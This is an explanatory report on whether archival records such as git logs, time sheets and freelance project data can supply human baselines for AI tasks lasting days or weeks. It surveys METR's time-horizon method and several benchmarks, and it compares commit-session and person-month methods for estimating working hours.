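# Using past project records as human baselines for AI tasks that last days or weeks

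## What a human baseline measures and why long tasks strain it

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task, used to judge an AI system that attempts the same task. Evaluators, the groups that test what AI systems can do, mostly get their baselines from commissioned attempts, in which they pay skilled people to do the task and time them. Another possible source is archival records of work that people did earlier for its own sake, such as a program's change history, a lab notebook or a competition's results table. Commissioned attempts work tolerably well for tasks that take minutes or hours, but they become slow and expensive for tasks that take days or weeks, which is the reason to consider archival records.

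Suppose a tiler renovates a bathroom. She spends six hours on Monday stripping the walls, lets the new plaster dry until Thursday, and then lays tiles for seven hours. On Friday she works for another customer, and the next Monday she spends three hours grouting. Her active hours, which exclude nights, waiting and other projects, total 16. The calendar time, from the first recorded event to the last, is a week. Task length is the measured or estimated working time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and her 16 hours are one measurement of it. An invoice that shows only the start and end dates would give the calendar time but not the active hours.

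Skilled people can take very different amounts of time on the same task, depending on how well they already know the project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave outside contractors a few real repair jobs from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both were competent programmers, but only the maintainer already knew the code. The length of a task therefore always depends on the kind of person doing it as well as on the task itself. METR chooses people who would plausibly do such work for a living but are new to the project. David Rein, one of the study's co-authors, explained on the podcast AXRP (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that timing random people would tell you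 little, because they don't do these tasks in the real world.

### From timed people to a time horizon

The best-known use of task length is the time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve gives an AI system a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices between file names to a 30-hour job.

People went first. The study drew on more than 800 human attempts, 2,529 hours in all. For each task the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs 4 hours and another 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours and the ordinary average 10. They preferred the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (a few people take very much longer than the rest), and it also predicted AI performance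 better. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Last, the researchers fitted a curve for each system:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

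In an invented example, a system gets ten tries at each of three tasks, which are 2, 8 and 32 hours long, and succeeds 8, 5 and 2 times. It succeeds half the time at 8 hours, so h = 8. Its odds of success on the 2-hour task are 8 to 2, or 4. The curve gives those odds as (8/2)^β, so β = 1. The 32-hour task, with odds of 2 to 8, gives the same β. (Real data never line up this neatly, so we choose the h and β that best fit all the results.) On this curve, the system should succeed on a 160-hour task, four weeks of full-time work, with probability 8/(8 + 160), or just under 5%. For an 80% success rate, tasks can be no longer than 2 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, so a slope near 1 is not far from what real systems showed.

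The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. If every task length in a suite is double its true value, every horizon will be doubled too, and the error can't be detected from the AI results. The source of the human times therefore needs close attention.

It is an assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with log t, where t is the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but is close to linear elsewhere. That is mildly reassuring for long tasks, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

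A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI system runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The work in a long task must also be connected, as in debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. A month of old project history counts as a month-long task only if its work is connected in this way.

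### A ruler and a rival

The time-horizon method uses the human baseline to measure a task's length. Evaluators fix the target, measure how long a person takes to reach it, and use that time to place the task on a scale. They don't compare the quality of the AI system's solution with the person's. Moderate errors in the measured time have a limited effect because the curve uses the logarithm of time. In the example above, treating an 8-hour task as a 10-hour one moves the predicted chance of success from 50% to 44%.

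In the other use, evaluators fix the time or the budget and compare the person's score with the machine's. That comparison is meaningful only if both worked under the same conditions, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists as the same instructions, response format and access to external tools.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), for example, tested how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks. Both experts and models had 40 hours of computing on one H100 (a high-end AI chip) and 120 hours of elapsed time, and they gave their instructions to the same coding agent, which ran the experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat it, with 2.3 times the experts' computing efficiency. Using the best attempt is usual when the baseline is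 a score for models to beat, but it would be odd when the baseline is meant to show how long a task typically takes.

One set of human attempts can sometimes be used both to compare AI scores with human scores and to measure task length in human working time. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, people had 8 hours to score as high as they could, which suits the first use. Kwa and colleagues adapted it to the second by rating each task at 8 hours and counting an AI run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked 7 to 9 hours. This conversion required both the hours worked and the score, and few archival records contain both.

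### Why length strains commissioned attempts

AI systems can now do tasks long enough that human baselines become awkward to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January announcement of a larger task suite, estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours in about ten months. By May the tasks in the larger suite were already too short, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with it. The suite has few long tasks, and Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for them are more often guesses than measurements.

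Cost is the obvious obstacle to collecting human baselines for long tasks. Rein estimated that the human attempts at METR's main set of tasks, most of which took hours, cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and expected attempts at tasks lasting weeks or months to get "pretty expensive".

Four commissioned attempts at a 160-hour task would take 640 hours and cost $76,160 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn report for their experts. Four attempts at a 2-hour task would cost $952, so one long task uses the budget of 80 short ones. A suite of fifty 160-hour tasks would cost $3.8 million.

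The true cost is probably higher. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million. At that rate, which is more than $310 an hour, the 640 hours would cost about $200,000. Grading would add to this. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand.

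Paying for an attempt also doesn't guarantee a usable time. In the two suites of longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below half. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for reasons the researchers could not determine, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also rewarded quitting a hard task early to start a more lucrative one. When the researchers applied the curve-fitting they used for AI systems to their own contractors, the contractors had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although the pay covered up to 8 hours per task. That figure is surely artificially low, as Kwa and colleagues believe, but it partly reflects how hard it is to keep paid strangers working on a long task.

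An attempt that stops before success is called censored, because it shows only that the task takes that person longer than the time spent. METR leaves censored attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. They are also why baselines need a budget for several attempts per task. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four attempts yield two successful times on average, at $38,080 each in the illustration, and one task in sixteen has none. If the chance is 30%, about one task in four has none.

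Long tasks also make recruitment difficult, because people skilled enough to provide a baseline tend to have jobs. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, let them work part-time over a four-week window and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After the first week, they extended only the best attempt at each paper. One of those four ended at the 24-hour mark, so the comparison at 48 hours rests on three papers and one person's work on each. Not all of the recorded hours were active work, because the time sheets also counted experiments that ran unattended overnight. Someone who can give ten hours a week would need 16 weeks for a 160-hour task. If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every 89 days, it would more than double in that time.

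### What the archives hold

People regularly finish projects that last days or weeks, and many of these projects leave records. Rein mentions that tasks found "in the wild" already exist and are more likely to resemble real work, though someone still has to port them into a testable form. The main kinds of record preserve different information.

| Record | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
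| Version-control log | Every commit (a saved, timestamped change in a system such as Git), with its author and exact content | Reading, thinking and testing between commits; work before the first one |
| Pull request (a proposed set of commits that colleagues review before it joins the main code) | The finished change, the discussion, opening and merging dates | Active hours; any split between work and waiting for a reviewer |
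| Issue tracker | A description of the problem, opening and closing dates, sometimes logged hours | Reliable hours in most projects; a clear statement of what counted as done |
| Time sheet | Active hours, as the worker reported them | Detail on what each hour produced; public access, usually |
| Research record, such as a lab notebook or a published paper with its code | The method, the result and some dates | Hours; in papers, most of the dead ends |
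| Competition table | Scores and submission times under common rules | The hours each entrant put in |

Researchers have to infer task length from most of these records. They usually group commits into sessions, which are runs of commits with no gap longer than a chosen cutoff, and treat each session as one stretch of work. If the timestamps are too sparse, someone can make a counterfactual estimate, a judgement of how long the finished work would have taken under stated conditions, such as without AI. Public records also carry a risk of contamination, because an AI system may recall a solution from its training data instead of working it out.

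A past project record can be used to measure how long a task takes a skilled person if it yields a defensible number of active hours, and an error of 25% may do little harm. To compare an AI's performance with a person's, the record would have to show what the person started from, which tools they had and how much time they were allowed. It would also have to preserve a result that the evaluator can score in the same way as the AI's. Time sheets seem better suited to measuring task length, and competition tables to comparing performance.

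## How current long-task evaluations obtain human times

For most of its shorter tasks, METR pays people to do the task and times them. For most of its longer tasks, it estimates the time. In the suite it introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks have a length of eight hours or more, and 26 of those lengths are estimates. The usual alternative to a time from past project records is therefore an estimate, and how good the recorded time has to be depends on how METR and other evaluators arrive at their figures.

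### METR's paid attempts

Kwa and colleagues drew their tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied its seven research-engineering tasks. Software Atomic Actions supplied the other 66, which are single steps that take a person less than a minute.

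For HCAST, METR contracted professionals in the relevant fields. Kwa and colleagues report that these professionals had about five years of experience on average and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The professionals worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and tried to reach a target score, which was also the pass mark for the AI. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and it threw out attempts that used a forbidden AI tool.

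METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, with one bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other people who tried the same task. The speed bonus probably makes the recorded times shorter than the same people would need on an ordinary working day. Few people whose work is in an archive were competing on speed, so an archival time for the same task might well be longer even if the worker was just as skilled.

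The eight-hour limit on paid time matters more for long tasks, because a contractor who needs eleven hours must either stop at eight or work the last three unpaid. HCAST includes a task rated at 30 hours, and that figure is very unlikely to have come from an ordinary paid attempt.

Suppose four contractors try a task. One succeeds after 4 hours and another after 6.25. A third gives up after 2 hours, and the fourth is still working when the paid time runs out at 8 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(4 × 6.25), and rates the task at 5 hours. It excludes the two unsuccessful attempts.

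This omission makes long tasks look too short, but METR describes an error in the opposite direction on its page about time horizons. Its contractors know less about the context than professionals doing equivalent work in their day jobs, so their times probably overstate how long those professionals would need. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they needed to remember, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. Time spent on instructions hardly matters in a task that takes a week, but time spent looking things up probably does.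 Looking things up leaves almost no trace in finished code, so anyone who wants hours from past project records to be comparable to METR's has to add that time back.

METR employees provided the times for the atomic actions, using a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much error for a two-second task. These 249 attempts took very little time, so nearly all of the study's 2,529 hours went into the 558 attempts at longer tasks, which averaged about four and a half hours each. Sixteen attempts at a single 160-hour task would take about as long as all of these attempts combined.

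### Where METR estimates

Kwa and colleagues had measured times for 148 of 169 tasks, or 88%. (The paper gives the total as both 169 and 170.) The atomic actions, which all had measured times, inflate this share. Without them, it falls to about 80%. The 21 tasks without a measured time are all in HCAST and make up more than a fifth of that suite.

For these tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They based their estimates on how long similar tasks had taken and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions. At least one person had completed each task, because METR wanted to be sure it was possible. Many of those people were in-house staff or worked under looser conditions, so their times did not count as measurements.

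A quality-assurance run is a little like an archival record, because someone did the work for another purpose and researchers later used its duration as evidence of the task's length. But the tester worked on the evaluation task itself. An evaluator who uses an old project also has to show that the original work and the AI's task are the same.

Estimated human times became much more common among long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five, reducing the measured share from 43% to 16%. This was a known weakness of the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

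Even the count of five measured long tasks may be too high. The RE-Bench tasks count as long only because of their fixed eight-hour rating. An appendix to Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to six RE-Bench tasks with this rating, and the original suite also had six measured long tasks. If these are the same six, METR had no long task for which it had timed people until they succeeded. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but having no such task would be consistent with the eight-hour pay limit.

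AI systems soon reached task lengths at which most human times were estimates. In March 2026 Cotra gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and added that she did not take the figure literally. The interval leaves out error in the human times, because METR computes its intervals by resampling task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and runs, and treats every human time as exactly right. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes task lengths as either observed or estimated, and both kinds go into the same curve.

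ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, because independent errors on many tasks partly average out. An error shared by all the tasks would have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger contractors, which could also alter the doubling time.

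Estimated human times seem to have distorted one of the trends that Kwa and colleagues measured. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. With these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

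The researchers attribute this to the annotators underestimating the easiest tasks the most, at least compared with the times METR's contractors needed. Weak AI systems succeed mainly on easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short. Stronger systems' horizons were less affected, which made progress look faster than it was. In METR's suite, the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, so errors in them would mostly affect the newest systems. Overestimates would make growth look too fast, and underestimates would make it look too slow.

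METR updated 53 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and gave 26 of them a new human time. Between the old and new estimates, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different set of tasks and to random noise, so the changes don't show how much the revised human times mattered.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. The human times for the longest tasks again seem to be estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes task difficulty as the time human testers took to finish. But it also describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues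 cover both estimation and paid attempts in an appendix called "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". METR probably still combines the two, relying more on estimates as tasks get longer.

A length in hours matters less for some of the new open-ended tasks, because they compare quality against human judgement or human performance, which doesn't require an estimate of how long the work takes. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

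### Fixing the hours and comparing the scores

An evaluator can give everyone the same amount of time instead of measuring how long a task takes. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven tasks. One task is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) run as fast as possible without changing what the script does. Another is to repair a model whose embeddings, the numbers that represent its words, are in the wrong order. Each participant, human or AI, starts with a working but poor solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to check the score.

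Participants don't have to finish the task, so an attempt that would count as a failure in HCAST still gives a usable result here. Of the expert attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the researchers' own reference solution. Eight hours was evidently enough to make some progress in most attempts, but not to reach a strong result.

The comparison depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The AI systems were OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the ranking is out of date.

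For the 32-hour result, Wijk and colleagues took four eight-hour attempts by different people and counted the best one. No expert worked on a task for 32 hours. This is a reasonable way to compare time budgets, but four people who each start afresh will not produce what one person could by the end of a week, because the later days of a long project build on the earlier ones.

An evaluation with a fixed time limit can still yield human times if the evaluator records scores along the way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, used a task much like the RE-Bench one with the fine-tuning script. Each participant had eight active hours and worked with one of two AI models, assigned at random. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. To get a task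 length, an evaluator would choose a score and find how long people typically take to reach it. The same method could work for an old project with dated intermediate versions, if each version still runs and someone can score it.

PaperBench includes commissioned human attempts for only four of its 20 papers. On the three papers with a 48-hour comparison, the best human attempts scored 41% on average and OpenAI's o1 scored about 27%. o1 was ahead early on, but people overtook it after about a day of work, so a comparison at eight hours would have favored o1. The other 16 papers have no human result, and the results from these four can represent them only if the two groups are about equally hard.

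### Taking the worker's word

Evaluators can also ask the people who wrote the task, or who once did the work, how long it takes. Asking requires almost no time or money, even for a task that takes several weeks, but their answers are hard to check.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expert time of more than 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours, for its 20 programming tasks. It compares this with an average of 207 minutes for Terminal-Bench 2, another set of programming tasks. The gap is plausible, since the LongCLI-Bench tasks average 104 source files and the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks average fewer than one. But the data attached to each task give an "estimated human completion time", and the description of how the tasks were built does not mention timing anyone as they solved one.

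Every task comes with a solution written by a person, which proves that it can be done. Preparing a task, including the requirements, solution and tests, took 40 hours on average. Recording the hours spent on the solution separately would have given a measured time for each task with hardly any extra work, though that time would probably be too short for a newcomer because the person who wrote the solution knew the task well.

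LongCLI-Bench also shows that even a correct number of hours may not be enough to place a task on a common scale. Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from research and engineering. They ran these candidates through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and dropped most of the assignments because Codex could already do them. The remaining assignments were therefore selected for being hard for AI. If an evaluator put them on a time-horizon curve with tasks that were not selected this way, AI systems would fail them more often than expected for their length, and the estimated horizons would be too short. Kwa and colleagues criticise many benchmarks for this kind of selection. Keeping only the past projects that current systems fail would cause the same problem.

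GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations in fields including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a legal brief or a technical drawing. They also reported how long the work takes. The average is about seven hours, and the longest tasks take several weeks. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's product with the human one without knowing which is which. GDPval uses the hours mainly to estimate what a task would cost at typical wages, so an error in them affects the estimated savings but not the quality comparison.

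The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to using past project records. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The hours and price come from the original job, so no one had to repeat the work. The average project took about 29 hours and cost about $630, and some took more than 100 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product as at least as good as the professional's.

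The prices allow a rough check on the hours. Dividing the average price by the average hours gives about $22 an hour, so a 100-hour project that sold for $50 would suggest a wrong entry, or hours that included something other than the job. The check can't catch moderate errors, because freelancers' rates vary widely and many charge a fixed price however long the work takes. It also can't show whether the hours included time spent waiting for a client or for a computer to render a video.

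The Remote Labor Index and GDPval include human work on much longer tasks than METR could afford to commission, but they mainly use it as a standard of quality. To use the workers' reported hours as task lengths for a time horizon, a researcher would have to trust the reports or time at least a sample of the same tasks to measure how inaccurate the reports are.

| Evaluation | Longest task | Source of human time | Share measured |
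|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite, from Kwa and colleagues | 30 hours | Paid attempts; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks | 148 of 169 tasks; 6 of 14 at eight hours or more |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from METR | 31 tasks of eight hours or more | Paid attempts; estimates for most long tasks | 5 of 31 at eight hours or more |
| RE-Bench, from Wijk and colleagues | 8 hours, by design | Fixed time limit | Human scores for all seven tasks; no completion times |
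| PaperBench | 48 hours in the human comparison | Paid part-time attempts, compared by score | 4 of 20 papers; 3 at 48 hours |
| LongCLI-Bench, from Feng and colleagues | More than 1,000 minutes on average | Estimates supplied with the tasks | No timed attempts described |
| GDPval | Several weeks | Reports by the professionals who wrote the tasks | Hours reported, not timed by the evaluators |
| Remote Labor Index | More than 100 hours | Hours from the original paid projects | Hours reported, not timed by the evaluators |

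## Recovering working hours from version-control logs

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index have a figure for hours worked because clients paid for the work. Most software projects have no such figure, but nearly all have a version-control log with the date of every saved change. Researchers and programmers have devised several ways to estimate working time from those dates. Some give hours for a single developer, and others person-years for thousands of contributors. A method that works at one scale can be badly wrong at the other.

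### What a commit stores

In Git, the most widely used version-control system, a commit stores the state of the project's files, a link to the commit before it, a message, and two names with a date each. The author wrote the change, and the author date is when they first committed it. The committer put this version of the commit into the history, and the committer date is when they did that. The two names and dates usually match when developers commit their own work. They differ when a maintainer applies somebody else's patch or when someone rewrites the history later. Comparing a commit with the one before it shows exactly which lines changed.

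Version-control logs record points in time but not how long anything took, as Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*. A commit at 16:00 doesn't show when the work on it began, so it may follow ten minutes of typing or three days of thought. Every method for recovering hours fills in the missing duration with an assumption, which causes most of the error.

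### From commits to sessions

To group commits into sessions, you sort one author's commits by date and start a new session wherever the gap between two commits is longer than the cutoff. Each session is counted as the time from its first commit to its last, plus a fixed lead-in to account for work before the first commit. The sum of the sessions is the author's estimated working time.

Suppose a developer commits at 09:10, 09:40, 11:05, 15:30 and 16:00, and each session gets a 30-minute lead-in. With a three-hour cutoff, the gap of 4 h 25 min after the 11:05 commit splits the day into sessions of 1 h 55 min and 30 min. Two lead-ins add an hour, for a total of 3 h 25 min. With a five-hour cutoff, there is one session of 6 h 50 min and one lead-in, for a total of 7 h 20 min.

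The calculation fits in one line:

H = G + L × S

Here H is the total, G is the sum of all gaps no longer than the cutoff, L is the lead-in and S is the number of sessions. Raising the cutoff past a gap of length g adds g to G and removes one session, so the total rises by g − L. In the example, g is 4 h 25 min and L is 30 min, so the two totals differ by 3 h 55 min. The five timestamps would be the same whether the developer spent the early afternoon on a difficult function, in which case the higher total is about right, or had lunch and two meetings, in which case the lower one is.

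Free tools do this calculation with different settings. *git hours* uses two hours for both the cutoff and the lead-in. *Git-time* uses a 90-minute cutoff and a 25-minute lead-in. According to its entry on the software index Ecosyste.ms, *git_time_extractor* uses a three-hour cutoff and a 30-minute lead-in, the same as in the example. For the five commits above, *git hours* gives 6 h 25 min, *Git-time* 3 h 15 min and *git_time_extractor* 3 h 25 min.

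*git hours* gives the highest figure because four of its hours are lead-in. Its cutoff and lead-in are both two hours, which has the advantage that the total never jumps at the cutoff. Gaps of up to two hours count in full, and longer gaps count as two hours. With the worked example's settings, a gap of 2 h 59 min counts in full, but a gap of 3 h 1 min counts as half an hour.

The instructions for *git hours* on Ecosyste.ms suggest a four-hour cutoff for developers who commit rarely and a five-hour lead-in for someone who works that long before the first commit of the day. This is sensible advice for a team measuring itself, but an evaluator studying someone else's project has to guess those habits from the log.

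### A session count from 2026

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes two programs that simulate the Atari 2600 games console and uses the session method to report how much work they took. The log has 373 commits over 29 calendar days. With a three-hour cutoff, the commits form 52 sessions that total 136.8 hours. The other 80% or so of the calendar time was idle, mostly because the lead programmer was traveling without reliable internet.

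Maier and colleagues chose a three-hour cutoff because it is far above the typical gap within a session, a median of about 13 minutes, and well below the long breaks between work periods. They call the result insensitive to the cutoff, but it rises by 53%, from 106 hours with a two-hour cutoff to 162 hours with a four-hour one. Both are still within a quarter of the three-hour figure, an error small enough to be acceptable for a time-horizon curve.

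Roughly 20 of the 372 gaps account for the difference between the 106-hour and 162-hour estimates. Moving the cutoff from two hours to three adds about 31 hours, so the log must contain 11 to 15 gaps between two and three hours long. Moving it from three to four adds about 25 hours, which means seven or eight more gaps. A researcher could read the commits on either side of each of these gaps and judge whether the change looks like hours of work or a few minutes' work after a break.

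The lead-in, the time added for work before a session's first commit, matters more. Maier and colleagues mention none and describe a session as running from its first commit to its last. A 30-minute lead-in would add 26 hours. The default settings of *git hours*, a two-hour cutoff and a two-hour lead-in, would give about 235 hours, because the cutoff produces some 65 sessions and each adds two hours. A two-hour lead-in is probably far too long for a project with a commit every 13 minutes. Still, common settings give totals from 106 to 235 hours for the same log, a factor of 2.2, which is about as large as the typical spread between people in METR's data.

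None of these figures is a human baseline, because AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, wrote much of the code. Maier and colleagues note that such agents run continuously instead of in eight-hour shifts. An agent can commit while the programmer sleeps, so some of the 137 hours may contain no human work. Maier and colleagues call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. Agents often commit under the developer's own name, which makes the problem hard to spot in other recent logs. An evaluator who wants human hours should probably look for projects from before coding agents became common, although those projects are more likely to be in AI systems' training data.

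### Different rules for different gaps

A single cutoff treats a four-hour gap in the afternoon the same as one around midnight. In *Calculating the Costs of Inner Source Collaboration by Computing the Time Worked*, Buchner and Riehle (2021) replaced the single cutoff with four rules. They wanted to help companies split salary costs between departments whose developers contribute to each other's software, mainly for tax purposes. Their data covered 29,000 commits by about 400 developers at one multinational company over a year and a half.

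If a developer's previous commit was less than six hours earlier, the whole gap counts as work, which was the case for 26% of commits. A gap of 12 to 36 hours almost certainly includes a night, so Buchner and Riehle estimate the working time from when people at the company usually commit. They take the share of all commits that fall in the same hours of the day as the gap and multiply it by the length of a working day. A gap of exactly 24 hours therefore counts as one working day. In one of their examples, a developer committed at 19:14 and next at 11:07 the following morning. The gap is almost 16 hours, but it counts as only 154 minutes of work because few people commit at night. For gaps of 6 to 12 hours, they combine the two methods, weighted by how much of the night the gap covers.

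The remaining commits, about 46%, had no earlier commit by the same author within 36 hours. For these, Buchner and Riehle fitted a line to the other commits:

minutes = 258.6 + 0.0427 × lines changed

The formula estimates about 4 h 19 min for a one-line fix and about 5 h 1 min for a 1,000-line change. The number of lines hardly affects the estimate because commits of the same size in the data took very different amounts of time. The formula therefore assigns nearly half of all commits roughly the same time, a little over four hours.

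The estimate can be wrong for a single project. Suppose the 09:10 commit in the worked example is the developer's first. The later gaps are all under six hours, so they count in full and add up to 6 h 50 min. The first commit adds at least 4 h 19 min, bringing the total to more than 11 hours. To work that long, the developer would have had to start before five in the morning.

Buchner and Riehle never determined the error for an individual commit. Their contacts at the company doubted that the method could get single commits right but found the division of work between projects realistic. Both judgments can be correct. If every estimate is double the true value, each project's share of the time is still right, and only the shares matter for splitting costs. The estimated length of a task, however, would be double the true length.

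### Counting full-time people

Robles and colleagues measure effort in person-months instead of hours. A person-month is one month of work by someone who gives the project 40 hours a week. They count how many people worked full-time on a project and treat everyone else as a fraction of a full-time worker.

The method uses a threshold θ, the number of commits over n months that marks a developer as full-time. A developer with at least θ commits counts for n person-months, and one with a smaller number, a, counts for n × a/θ. Robles and colleagues use six-month periods because many projects release new versions about that often. With a threshold of 12, someone with 2 commits in six months counts for one person-month, someone with 6 counts for three, and anyone with 12 or more counts for six.

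To set the threshold, the researchers sent 6,699 emails to contributors to six large open-source projects and received 1,028 replies, about 15%. Respondents reported whether they worked on the project full-time, part-time or occasionally, and how many hours a week they spent on it. The researchers then compared these answers with commit counts and chose, for each project, the threshold that best separated the full-time developers from the rest.

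They measured "best" in an unusual way:

goodness = 1 − |FP − FN| / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of full-time developers that the threshold identifies correctly, FP is the number of other developers it wrongly counts as full-time, and FN is the number of full-time developers it misses. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a threshold that misses 20 full-time developers and wrongly includes 20 part-time ones still counts the right number of full-time developers and gets a perfect score of 1. This makes sense for estimating a project total, but a good score is weak evidence that any one developer was classified correctly.

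| Project | Commits in six months that mark a full-time developer |
|---|---|
| OpenStack (cloud software) | 12 |
| Moodle (online courses) | 14 |
| WebKit (browser engine) | 16–19 |
| Linux (operating system) | 17 |
| Ceph (data storage) | 24 |
| MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia) | 36–37 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of three, which Robles and colleagues attribute to how the projects review code. OpenStack requires two maintainers to approve a change and encourages developers to combine their commits into one before merging, so each commit represents more work. Ceph and MediaWiki have lighter reviews and more small commits. Robles and colleagues hypothesize that a project without its own survey could use the threshold of a project with similar practices.

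For OpenStack, the method gives 8,655 person-months up to the end of 2013. A threshold of 9, which fits the survey nearly as well, gives 9,683, or 12% more, so the estimate is fairly stable within the plausible range. Without the survey, a single commit might have been enough to count as full-time, which would about double the estimate to 17,400.

Robles and colleagues acknowledge that the method misclassifies some developers. A full-time developer with 6 commits in OpenStack, for example, would count for three person-months instead of six. Such errors largely cancel in the total. After offsetting, one misclassified developer remained in each of OpenStack, Linux and Ceph, and none in the other three projects. But this count covers only the people who answered the survey, and the researchers had fitted the threshold to those same people. There were no time sheets to compare with, so nobody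 knows the true effort. The closest thing to an outside check is that OpenStack members found the figures reasonable. The method gives about 440 full-time equivalents for the second half of 2013, while the OpenStack Foundation put the number of professional developers at over 250, so the two agree only loosely. Robles and colleagues also can't promise meaningful results for small projects.

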